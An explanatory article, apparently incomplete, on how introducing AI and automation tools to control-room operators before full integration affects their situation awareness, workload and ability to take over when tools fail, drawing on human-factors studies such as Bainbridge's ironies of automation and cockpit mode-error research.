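# Introducing AI tools into operators' work before integration is complete, and how this affects their handling of failures

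## What operators do and when an AI tool counts as integrated

An operator is a person who monitors and controls a complex system in real time and must act when something goes wrong. Air traffic controllers, power-grid dispatchers, ships' officers, process-plant technicians and intensive-care nurses all do work of this kind. They have long shared it with autopilots, alarm systems and automatic controllers, and organisations now add AI tools, many of which learned their behaviour from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote down. Integration means fitting such a tool into the work: its interface, data, procedures, training, staffing and fallback, as well as its software connections. (Fallback is the method, equipment and staff that operators turn to when the tool is unavailable or they do not trust it.)

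Integration takes longer than installation, so operators may use a tool every day while parts of its integration are still missing. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, launched its traffic-planning tool SMART around Washington in September 2026 while still testing it and training employees, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. The worry is how operators will cope if a tool fails during that period and they have to carry on without it. Most of the relevant research is about automation that predates machine learning, and much of it describes how automation affects operators whether or not it was introduced in a hurry.

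### One night shift

The example here is an invented chemical plant with a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the bottom, the lighter product leaves at the top, and a pump returns some of that product to the column to keep the components well separated. The plant has recently bought an AI tool that forecasts the product's purity and recommends a steam setting. In automatic mode, the tool adjusts the steam itself.

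The operator's shift starts at 7:00 in the evening, and she arrives at 6:40. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same habit among people who control a plant by hand, who may come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. The colleague going off shift mentions that the feed will switch to another tank at midnight and that a steam valve has been sticking. She then spends most of the evening monitoring, going round the displays and comparing each reading with what she expected.

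At ten o'clock the temperature near the top of the column rises slowly by two degrees. Either heavier material is moving up the column or the thermometer is faulty. Readings lower down have risen as well, so the operator diagnoses the first. She trims the steam and then waits, because the column takes many minutes to respond and a second correction made too early would make it oscillate. She also coordinates with others, sending a field technician to look at the sticking valve and warning the unit next door that its supply may be impure for half an hour.

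At ten past three in the morning, the return pump stops and the alarms start. This is a bad time for a failure. Johnsen and Park note in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (2025) that the accidents at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Bhopal all occurred between midnight and five in the morning. The operator cuts the steam and the feed, asks the technician to start the spare pump, and holds the column steady while the pressure comes down. Until this is done, she has no time to ask why the pump stopped or whether to bring the column back or shut it down.

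### Awareness, workload and mental models

What the operator knew at ten o'clock is an example of situation awareness. *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Endsley, 1995) divides this into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The operator saw the temperature rise, understood that heavy material was climbing, and expected bad product within about twenty minutes. A newcomer might have seen the temperature rise without understanding what it meant or anticipating what would follow.

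Failures at the first level are fairly common. Johnsen and Park cite an analysis of 23 accidents involving supply ships in the oil and gas industry, in which poor perception was a cause in 13, apparently because of poor interfaces or insufficient training. They also object to the verdict that an operator "lost" situation awareness, because they think the system's design usually gave the person too little information or too little time. In their view, an investigation that stops at that verdict blames the operator for the system's flaws.

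Workload is the attention and time a task demands, relative to what the operator has available. Trimming the steam is light work at ten and heavy work at ten past three, even though the operator's actions are the same. Johnsen and Park cite a benchmark from EEMUA 191, an industry guideline on alarms, that an operator can handle about six high-priority alarms an hour. A failed pump could easily set off six in the first minute. An AI tool may lower workload, but it may also raise it because checking its advice is itself a task.

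The operator also has a mental model of the tool, a working idea of what it does, when she can rely on it and when it errs. For example, she may know that its forecasts are good in steady running but poor for an hour after a change of feed. This is useful to know, and if nobody told her, she may have had to learn it from bad forecasts. When her model is wrong or incomplete, she is open to an automation surprise, in which the tool does something she did not expect or fails to do something she did. Suppose the feed changes at midnight and the tool drops out of automatic mode, which it shows with a small change of icon. For twenty minutes she believes the tool is adjusting the steam, when nobody is.

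She switches the tool back on. At one o'clock a laboratory sample comes back impure while the tool's forecast still looks fine, and she follows the forecast. This is over-reliance, which means following a tool's output, or leaving it unchecked, when available evidence would have shown that it was wrong. The tool is in a silent failure, meaning that it keeps producing plausible but wrong output without raising an alarm, perhaps because a fouled sensor is feeding it a steady false reading.

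By ten past three she has watched the tool control the steam for almost three hours. When the pump stops, the tool switches itself off. The takeover (her resumption of the task) begins badly because she does not know how far open the steam valve is or which way the tool has been moving it. An operator is out of the loop when she has been watching a tool do a task and is slower or less able to resume it than if she had been doing it herself.

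### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper, written when she was a psychologist at University College London, explains why a competent person ends up in that state. She uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect. In her account, the designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automates as much as possible. The first irony is that the designer's own errors can be a major source of operating problems. The second is that the operator is left with whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. This is an arbitrary collection of tasks, often without much support for doing them. The main ones are watching that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

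Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. This skill, especially timing, fades without use. A once-expert operator who now spends her shifts watching may therefore handle the plant like a beginner, and she will have trouble telling whether the fault or her own corrections are causing the swings.

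It requires knowledge as well. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching alone gives them little they can use. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant, made up more of predictions and half-formed plans than of raw readings. That picture takes time to build, as operators' early arrival in the control room suggests, so an operator who has to act at once must rely on minimal information.

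When the automatic system takes over the routine work, the operator loses the practice that work gave her. She still handles the rare cases, which arise when something is already wrong with the process. At those times she should have more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation has reduced her skill and increased her workload.

Monitoring is hard to sustain. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system has failed. Some plants make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

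The company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and considers more variables, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the sticking valve in the example lets too little steam through, the controller opens it further, and the temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate.

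Bainbridge's remedies include having operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator at plants where the first idea would seem absurd. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

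This five-page argument rests on other people's studies of process operators and pilots and tests nothing itself. It has lasted, though. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three technology-dependent domains to identify where the ironies persist. AI tools probably make matters worse in one respect, because they are most likely to fail in the unusual situations for which operators are out of practice. Johnsen and Park list brittleness among the tools' weaknesses, meaning that they perform well only in situations that their programming or training data cover.

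Operators would lose practice however slowly a plant introduced the column tool. A hurried introduction also deprives them of the simulator time and better displays that Bainbridge wanted as compensation.

### Which part of the job the tool takes over

How much an operator loses depends on which tasks she has stopped doing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four kinds of task, each of which can be automated to varying degrees. A tool can gather information, for example by collecting readings from two hundred sensors onto one screen. It can interpret that information, as the column tool does when it forecasts purity. It can choose an action, here by recommending a steam setting, and it can carry out the action by moving the valve.

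The division is useful because "we are getting an AI tool" doesn't specify the operator's new job. If the tool only gathers readings, she still does all the thinking and depends on the readings being right and complete. If it also interprets them, she may stop making her own forecast, which is the third level of situation awareness. If it recommends settings, her task becomes accepting or rejecting advice. If it also controls the valve, she becomes a monitor in Bainbridge's sense. Parasuraman and his co-authors want designers to judge each choice first by how it affects people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (close to over-reliance as used above) and skills. Designers then consider reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

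One switch moves the column tool from choosing actions to carrying them out, so the operator's job can change mid-shift. Bainbridge, drawing on earlier experiments, writes that a person working with a computer must know which tasks it is handling and how. Otherwise they will have the same problems as a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility.

The scheme is more doubtful as a predictor of how operators will behave. Replying to comments by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from real life. They accept that outcomes probably depend on more than information processing. The four kinds of task are still a good way to describe what a tool does, but they are a weak basis for forecasting how a night crew will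 cope with it, which is a reason to look at everything around the tool as well.

### A six-part test of integration

For the operator's purposes, an AI tool counts as integrated only when it meets six conditions, each of which protects a different capacity. A project team may well call it integrated as soon as the software connection works.

| Part | In place when | Operator capacity at risk without it |
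|---|---|---|
| Live data and interface | The tool reads current data, and the normal displays show its output, its mode and the age of its inputs | Perceiving the state of the plant and of the tool |
| Written procedures | They state when to use the tool, when to set it aside and who decides | Coordinating with colleagues under pressure |
| Trained staff | Everyone on the roster has worked with the tool, including on cases where it errs | Forming a correct mental model |
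| Rehearsed fallback | Crews have run the process without the tool, using the people and equipment they would have at night | Taking over, and the manual skill behind it |
| Validation with real operators | Operators from the site have used the tool on realistic cases, failures among them, before it enters service | Detecting the tool's errors within a bearable workload |
| Control of updates | No change to the tool or its data reaches the console before someone has tested it and told the operators | Keeping the mental model correct |

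Most of these appear in Johnsen and Park's account of what keeps people in control of safety-critical systems, though not as a single test. They based the account on the literature, accident cases, interviews and workshops with experts, so it has the authority of experienced judgement but cannot show how much harm each omission does. They also recommend rating technology readiness (whether the equipment is mature) alongside human readiness (whether people can work with it). A mature tool could still be hard for people to work with.

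A partly connected interface may be more dangerous than no interface. If laboratory results reach the column tool a day late, it still displays a purity forecast, with nothing to show that the forecast is based on old data.

Procedures and training can meet requirements on paper but still not help operators at the console. Bainbridge observed that written procedures cannot cover every event, so operators have to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes up her notion of a solution that increases the problem and applies it to the way human factors engineering relies on training, procedures, design and automation. The same problem can affect any checklist, including this one. A fifty-page procedure can satisfy an auditor but be too long to use during a failure,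 so an assessment should check whether an operator can use the procedure in the time she would have.

The fallback has to include information as well as controls. Bainbridge warned of major problems for operators who are highly practised with computer-generated displays and then lose them in an emergency. Operators who have come to rely on an AI tool's summary to read the plant would face the same problems if they lost it. This part of the fallback does not develop on its own over time. Johnsen and Park cite a 2014 review of 30% of North Sea control rooms that found poor support for operators in non-routine situations and emergencies. The review covered control rooms already in operation and did not concern new AI tools.

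Validation is easy to confuse with shadow running, in which the tool runs on live data but operators neither see nor act on its output. Shadow running can test whether the forecasts are accurate, but not whether an operator would notice a bad one. Johnsen and Park ask for systematic user testing that includes deviations and edge conditions, which is much closer to what operators will face.

The test for integration should cover updates because a tool that passes may behave differently after one. The relevant measure is update compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. An update can improve average accuracy and still introduce errors in cases where the operator had learned to trust the tool.

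People complain about "the new system" in similar terms whether it is late, unfinished or badly supported, but these problems need different remedies. A tool is late if it is not in service by the planned date. This need not harm operators as long as the old way of working is intact. It does harm them if the plant has already taken the second operator off the night roster in expectation of the tool, because the remaining operator has more work and no tool to help her. Operators can also forget their training if they take the course in spring and first use the tool in autumn. The plant should restore the staffing and repeat the training, and it should not shorten validation to make up for lost time.

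A tool is unfinished if it is in service with one or more of the six parts missing, and the table shows which capacity each missing part puts at risk. Until the missing part is in place, the organisation can withdraw the tool or restrict what it does. For example, if there is no rehearsed fallback, the column tool might still recommend settings while the operator controls the steam herself.

A finished but poorly supported tool had all six parts on its first day and has since lost some of them. The decline can begin at project handover, when the builders pass the tool, its documents and its support to the organisation that runs it. The engineer who understood the forecasts moves to another job, new recruits get a slide deck instead of practice, and nobody repeats the fallback drill. Johnsen and Park count outdated procedures, poor training and uncorrected model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy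 as conditions move away from the training data) among the traps that lead operators into error. The operator loses the same capacities as with an unfinished tool, but the loss is harder to spot because the acceptance records are complete and correct. After handover, someone at the plant has to be responsible for the tool and have the money and authority to run the drills again.

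## Working out how the tool changes the operator's job and workload

When a plant buys an AI tool, the supplier can usually describe what the tool will do, but the plant has to work out what its operators will do afterwards, which is harder. This requires a task analysis, which lists what operators do and what each task requires. The plant needs one list for the current job and another for the job once the tool is in use. Endsley notes that automation changes the amount and type of workload, the tasks people perform, how they perform them and the displays they work from. Estimating only the time the tool will save would miss most of these changes.

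### Listing the tasks before and after

The analyst should start by watching whole shifts, nights included, and asking operators about the last few times something went wrong. Written procedures are a poor starting point because they tend to leave out informal work, such as the call to the unit next door. For each task, the analyst records who does it now, who will do it with the tool, what the operator learned in passing by doing it, and what work the tool adds. Part of the list for the distillation column might look like this:

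| Task | Now | With the tool | What the operator learned by doing it | Work the tool adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast purity | Operator | Tool | Which way the column is drifting, and how certain that is | Comparing the forecast with laboratory results |
| Trim the steam | Operator | Tool in automatic mode, otherwise operator | How quickly the column responds, and that the valve is sticking | Watching the mode and the valve position |
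| Record laboratory results | Operator, on paper | Operator, on paper and in the tool | How far her own estimate was out | Entering each result a second time |
| Prepare for a change of feed | Operator | Operator | What is in the new tank | Entering the new composition, and deciding when to rely on the forecasts again |
| Warn the unit next door | Operator | Operator | How much impurity the neighbours can tolerate | Explaining a forecast she did not make |

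Analysts can easily overlook what the operator learns in passing, because nobody assigned it to her as a task. For example, an operator who trims the steam by hand notices a sticking valve because the temperature responds late. She loses that clue when the tool compensates for the valve in automatic mode. The analyst has to say where she will get that information instead. A trend of the valve position on the main display might be enough, or a few minutes of manual control each shift. If nobody can name a replacement, the design has a gap that the plant can still close before the tool enters service.

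The added work depends a good deal on how complete the integration is. Operators always have to check a tool's advice, since advice that nobody checks amounts to automatic control. But they often have to enter data by hand only because a software connection isn't ready. They may also have to run the old and new systems together, keeping up the paper log and their own estimates until the plant is satisfied with the tool. Each time the two systems disagree, someone has to decide which to follow. Data entry and running both systems are supposed to be temporary, but they fall in the weeks when operators know the tool least. The plan should set an end date for this extra work and provide extra staff until then.

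The analyst should complete the lists for steady running, a busy period and a shift when the tool stops working. On that shift, the operator gets all her old tasks back and must also find out what the tool was doing when it stopped.

It helps to know why the organisation wants the tool. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) attributes the pressure to automate to the need for safety and efficiency, the availability of the technology and the wish to support controllers. Efficiency may include cuts in staffing. An organisation that is counting on such cuts is relying on saved hours that no one has yet measured, so leaving the added work off the list will do more harm there than elsewhere.

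### Quiet hours and busy hours

Organisations often automate to relieve operators at peak times, as Metzger and Parasuraman observe in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005). A tool can easily add to the workload at those times instead. It is best at regular, predictable work, which makes up most of the work in quiet periods. When operators are busy, conditions are changing and the tool's output is less certain. They have to enter new data, check the advice more closely and decide whether to keep using it, all while doing their other work.

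Suppose that trimming the steam takes the operator 20 minutes in a quiet hour and watching the tool do it takes five, so the tool saves her 15 minutes. In the hour after a change of feed, she used to spend 35 minutes on trimming and 20 on telephone calls and other tasks, 55 minutes in all. The tool's forecasts are poor for that hour, so she still trims by hand. She also spends five minutes entering the new composition and ten considering advice that she rejects, so she now has 70 minutes of work to do in that hour.

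If a tool saves 165 minutes of work over eleven hours of a twelve-hour shift but adds 15 minutes in the other hour, the net saving is two and a half hours. That would still be a bad reason to take the second operator off the shift, because the tool increases the workload in that one hour. An estimate of workload should therefore cover the worst hour as well as the average one.

The worst hour is probably also when operators are least able to make up for the tool's mistakes. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students work through three half-hour scenarios of simulated air traffic control. The automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other) correctly, and participants had to notice and resolve the other six themselves. Every three minutes the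 simulation paused while they rated their workload, fatigue and trust. After participants reported a workload above their own average, they resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation missed. An earlier experiment by the same team found no effect of workload, so the result needs repeating, preferably with working controllers.

For busy periods, the analyst should also compare the time it takes to check a recommendation with the time available. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded power line will disconnect itself in 15 minutes and the remedy takes five, the operator has ten minutes to notice the problem, choose a remedy and start it. A recommendation that takes eight minutes to check leaves two for everything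 else. The operator will then tend to accept it unchecked or ignore it, and the analyst should record it as advice the operator cannot use in time.

### The time alerts take

Tools that raise alerts need a calculation of their own, because the burden depends on how rare real faults are. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 checks in a shift, and ten of them concern a real fault. It detects 95% of the real faults and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy readings. Both rates sound respectable, but they work out as follows:

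- real faults flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- healthy readings flagged: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8
- total alerts: about 209, of which about 4.5% are real
- time at two minutes per alert: about 419 minutes, or seven hours

Statisticians call the share of alerts that are real the positive predictive value. If *p* is the proportion of checks that concern a real fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share is

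*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Because *p* is only 0.001 here, the number of alerts depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising detection from 95% to 100% adds half a real alert per shift, which barely changes the workload. Cutting false positives from 2% to 0.2% leaves about 29 alerts, roughly a third of them real, which take about an hour to handle. But a tool set to flag fewer healthy readings will usually miss more real faults, so the plant has to choose a balance between the two. To do that, it needs to know how many checks the tool makes in a shift, which an accuracy figure doesn't include.

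The tool's 209 alerts over twelve hours average about 17 an hour. The industry benchmark mentioned earlier was about six high-priority alarms an hour, although many of the tool's alerts might deserve a lower priority. The alerts are also unlikely to arrive evenly. If 40 arrive in the hour after a change of feed, checking them will take 80 minutes.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the operator must check each alert separately. One fouled sensor could cause dozens of the false alerts, and she could deal with these together if the display grouped them. Without such help, she will have to save time another way. Spending only 20 seconds on each alert would cut the total to 70 minutes, but that may not be enough time to recognise the nine or ten that matter. She would also still have to make her own rounds of the displays, because the tool misses one real fault every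 two shifts on average.

### How operators lose understanding along with the task

An operator can have plenty of time and still understand the process less well than before. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, and studied what happened when the system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had while the system was working.

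The authors thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who plans a route has to work out how the distances and obstacles affect the journey, but someone given a finished route can look at the same information without doing that. The same could happen to the column operator once she reads a purity forecast instead of making one. The expert system was an early kind of AI, and the experiment tested the effect of automation itself rather than of a rushed introduction.

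Automated aids can affect experienced professionals too. Metzger and Parasuraman gave fully qualified air traffic controllers an aid that detected coming conflicts in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposal to let pilots choose their own heading, height and speed, with controllers stepping in only when aircraft get too close. In one experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the other, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

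That comparison shows that qualified controllers can do worse with an imperfect aid than without one, but it covers only one conflict, so it cannot show how often this happens. A task analysis of their job might help explain why it happens. Controllers who search for conflicts themselves have to keep working out where each aircraft is going, so they already know this when the next problem arises. If an aid does the searching, they no longer need to work this out and may do so less, even if the plan for the new system assumes that they will carry on as before.

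### Automating more of the task

These two studies raise the question of whether operators are worse off the more a tool does. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe an expected pattern in which more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes matters worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. They base it on a meta-analysis led by Onnasch in 2014, which statistically combined 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the automation did a task more fully or did more of the later tasks, such as choosing and carrying out actions.

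Because the experiments measured very different things, the researchers compared rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions once by degree of automation and once by result. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the rankings match completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
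|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation went with better routine performance, lower workload, poorer awareness and poorer performance after a breakdown. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These figures describe how consistently the rankings agreed, not the size of the effects, so −0.34 does not mean that people performed a third worse. In these breakdowns, the automation failed completely and participants had to take back the whole task. In a silent failure, the operator must first realise that something is wrong.

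The experiments behind the averages disagree a lot. Of the 12 that measured workload, six found that it fell as automation increased, four found no relationship, and two found that it rose steeply. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reported one of the two steep rises. The ranking method is also coarse, since it treats any difference that is not statistically significant as a tie. Metzger and Parasuraman's study has a correlation of zero on every measure in the meta-analysis, even though both of its experiments found differences.

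The researchers had expected workload to fall almost by definition, since the person does less when the automation does more. But they added the condition that starting up and monitoring the automation should not create demanding new tasks. A tool with missing data connections and an old system running beside it is unlikely to meet that condition, so a plant should be wary of using this research to predict how much work a half-integrated tool will save.

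The best-known result concerns the point at which automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions. For the column tool, this is the step from forecasting purity to recommending a steam setting. In the six experiments that compared both sides of this boundary, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and that with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers' explanation is that choosing actions themselves helps people maintain situation awareness, so those who no longer choose are more vulnerable when the automation fails.

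The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same group in Berlin ran both. One of them, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), compared three automated aids. The boundary is a sensible place to look for problems, but two studies are too few to make it a design rule. Endsley and Kaber's results also suggest that choosing is not all that matters, because people recovered worse from a failure when they no longer carried out the task themselves.

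The meta-analysis found no degree of automation that brought benefits without drawbacks, and recommended keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a poor takeover would have serious consequences. The newer experiment by Griffiths and colleagues gives this some support. Half of their students used automation that highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same height and left the students to decide what to do. The other half used automation that resolved conflicts itself. When the automation missed a conflict, the students who had been making the decisions resolved it faster.

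### The dispute over expert operators

Most of this evidence comes from students, who were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Only three experiments used experts. Operators have years of experience with a process far more complicated than a laboratory task, so they may react to automation differently.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped crews test the plant's pressure-relief system. Crews worked by hand or with one of three degrees of automation, with eight crews in each condition. During the test a valve failed to close. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with this failure, and it improved their situation awareness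 by the study's measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

Jamieson and Skraaning had long held doubts. Their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) trace their disillusionment to four studies. Their underlying objection is that simple and complex technical systems differ in kind. Because nobody can predict a complex system's behavior from its parts, they would rather build design principles from observations of complex work than derive predictions from laboratory results.

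Wickens and colleagues welcomed a study with real operators but rejected its conclusion. The most important of their five objections is that the valve that failed was part of the plant, while the procedure system kept working throughout. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, so a proper test would have made the procedure system stop or recommend a wrong step. They argue that it is quite plausible that an aid for managing faults helps crews manage them as long as the aid itself is working.

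Wickens and colleagues also question the measure of situation awareness, which recorded whether operators knew which readings were important in a given situation. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. The operators' ratings of their own experience of being out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern, and Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it could not test the benefits against the costs. Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a real difference.

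The objection about the valve seems logically decisive to me, but it does not show that the lumberjack effect holds for complex work.

The laboratory finding holds for novices who suddenly have to take back a task that automation was doing. Wickens and his co-authors accept that nobody has yet established how far it applies to experts, and their meta-analysis included few of them. The nuclear study is reasonable evidence that automation need not harm an expert crew's handling of a plant fault while the automation keeps working. We don't yet know whether expert crews cope worse with the loss of a more capable tool.

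A task analysis should therefore cover three separate cases: a plant fault while the tool is working, a tool failure while the plant is running normally, and both together. In the example, the column tool switches itself off when the return pump stops, so the operator loses its help just as the plant fault begins. The nuclear crews, by contrast, kept their tool's help. Neither they nor most of the laboratory participants used machine learning, and none of these experiments compared a careful introduction of a tool with a hurried one.

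### AI advice in grid, rail and air traffic control rooms

Studies of newer AI tools in working control rooms have so far described the operator's job more than they have measured the tools' effects. Mussi and colleagues drew on workshops with grid, railway and air traffic organisations to describe how operators now make decisions. Grid operators look for solutions by hand and test them in simulations. They rely heavily on experience and have little access to automated assistants. Railway staff reschedule trains around disruptions, sometimes within minutes, and a local change can spread delays through the network. Air traffic supervisors decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace using information scattered over several platforms. Mussi and colleagues also set out what AI assistants for these jobs should do, but their perspective paper does not report a trial.

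TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, already uses a tool of this kind called GridOptions. It recommends ways to relieve congestion, which occurs when lines cannot carry all the available power. Operators can often relieve congestion by reconfiguring the grid's connections, which is generally preferable to paying for changes in generation or cutting it back. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed work in TenneT's control room and used GridOptions in realistic scenarios to design a better interface for operators and AI. He did not set out to measure whether the tool had changed the operators' workload.

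In his account, renewable power has made congestion more frequent and safety margins narrower, so operators intervene more often and have less time to find the best solution. New tools have also added a lot of information to the control room, spread across separate systems, and operators have to search through several of them when forecasts don't match real conditions. Comparing workload before and after GridOptions would therefore mix the tool's effect with the effect of the job getting harder. To separate the two, TenneT would need to compare similar congestion problems handled with and without the tool, and count the time operators spend moving between systems.

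The analysis would also have to cover what operators learn by finding solutions themselves. An operator who tries four grid configurations in a simulator sees why three fail, and that knowledge may be useful an hour later when a line trips. If GridOptions finds the fourth configuration for her, she may also need to see the ones it rejected. Koster describes the advice from present tools as one-directional, in that they send the operator context and recommendations but receive nothing back. If she rejects a recommendation because a field crew is working at the substation, she may have to recognise and reject the same idea again at the next update, and that work belongs on the list too.

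## Making the tool's actions predictable to operators

A task analysis shows what operators will have to watch once a tool is in use. They can't watch every reading all the time, so they also need to be able to predict what the tool will do.

Automation surprises tend to develop in the same way. The tool changes state, or acts on an input that the operator isn't looking at, and the display doesn't make this obvious. She expects the tool to carry on as before, so she has no reason to check. She finds out when the process behaves unexpectedly.

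Suppose the column tool holds the steam steady whenever its latest laboratory result is more than four hours old. One night a result is late, and a status line changes from AUTO to AUTO-H. The operator sees AUTO and assumes that the tool is still adjusting the steam. Half an hour later the product is impure. The tool worked as designed, so an engineer looking for a fault would find none.

### Mode error

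The best evidence on these surprises comes from airline cockpits. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode when the device is in another. This can happen only when a person has lost track of the mode and the same action has different effects in different modes. In one aircraft, for example, pilots used the same display to enter either a vertical speed or an angle of descent, and 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees.

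In a simple device such as a word processor, a mode error does no harm until the user does something. Cockpit automation can change mode without any action by the pilot, either on reaching a target or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Pilots can therefore also make errors by failing to step in. Sarter and Woods call the ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does "mode awareness".

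Sarter and Woods use the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore as an example. The pilot put the aircraft into a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines go to idle and the automation holds the chosen speed by lowering the nose. There were at least three ways to enter this mode, including selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude it was already heading for. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know he was that close, so he would not have expected the mode to change. The crew discovered the mode change only ten seconds before impact, which was too late to recover with the engines at idle.

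### What pilots understood and noticed

Sarter and Woods also studied how well pilots understood the flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Among those with no previous experience of this type of cockpit, 72% said that the automation still surprised them, compared with 42% of the 19 pilots who had flown one before.

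In one of the incidents the pilots described, a crew had programmed a descent, but the aircraft flew level past the point where it should have started down. Air traffic control had earlier told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and they had not changed the cruising altitude in the computer. While they worked this out, the airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet per minute because the computer was trying to get back to its planned path, and this triggered an alert at air traffic control.

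Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, the computer stopped holding the vertical speed they had chosen because that speed was taking the airspeed out of the target range. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically. In three reports, part of the system had failed and the pilots could not tell which parts were still working.

In a follow-up experiment, 20 pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had line experience of the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than 30% had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 70% had trouble with each of seven less familiar tasks, most of which involved failures or predicting what the system would do.

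In one of these tasks, the experimenters asked the pilots how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed, the automatic throttle is still in control and will push the power back up unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left this step out. Three of them remembered it when prompted, so they had the knowledge but did not apply it. Of the four who answered correctly without prompting, one thought disconnecting the throttle was just standard procedure and did not know its purpose.

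The researchers chose these situations because earlier pilots had found them difficult, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary flights. But they show that people can use a system fluently in routine work without understanding how it behaves when something goes wrong. A plant could easily miss the same gap if it judges its operators' readiness by how smoothly they use a new tool on quiet shifts.

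An indication on the display only helps operators who look at it and understand it. Mumaw and Billman illustrate this in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* with a 2007 experiment by Sarter and others, which tracked the eyes of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight readings, such as airspeed, much more than at the indications of what the automation was doing. They often failed to check that the mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the system changed mode. In other cases they looked at the indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Mumaw and Billman add that people may also be aware of information they have not looked at directly, so eye movements can either overstate or understate awareness.

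### The dispute over surprises

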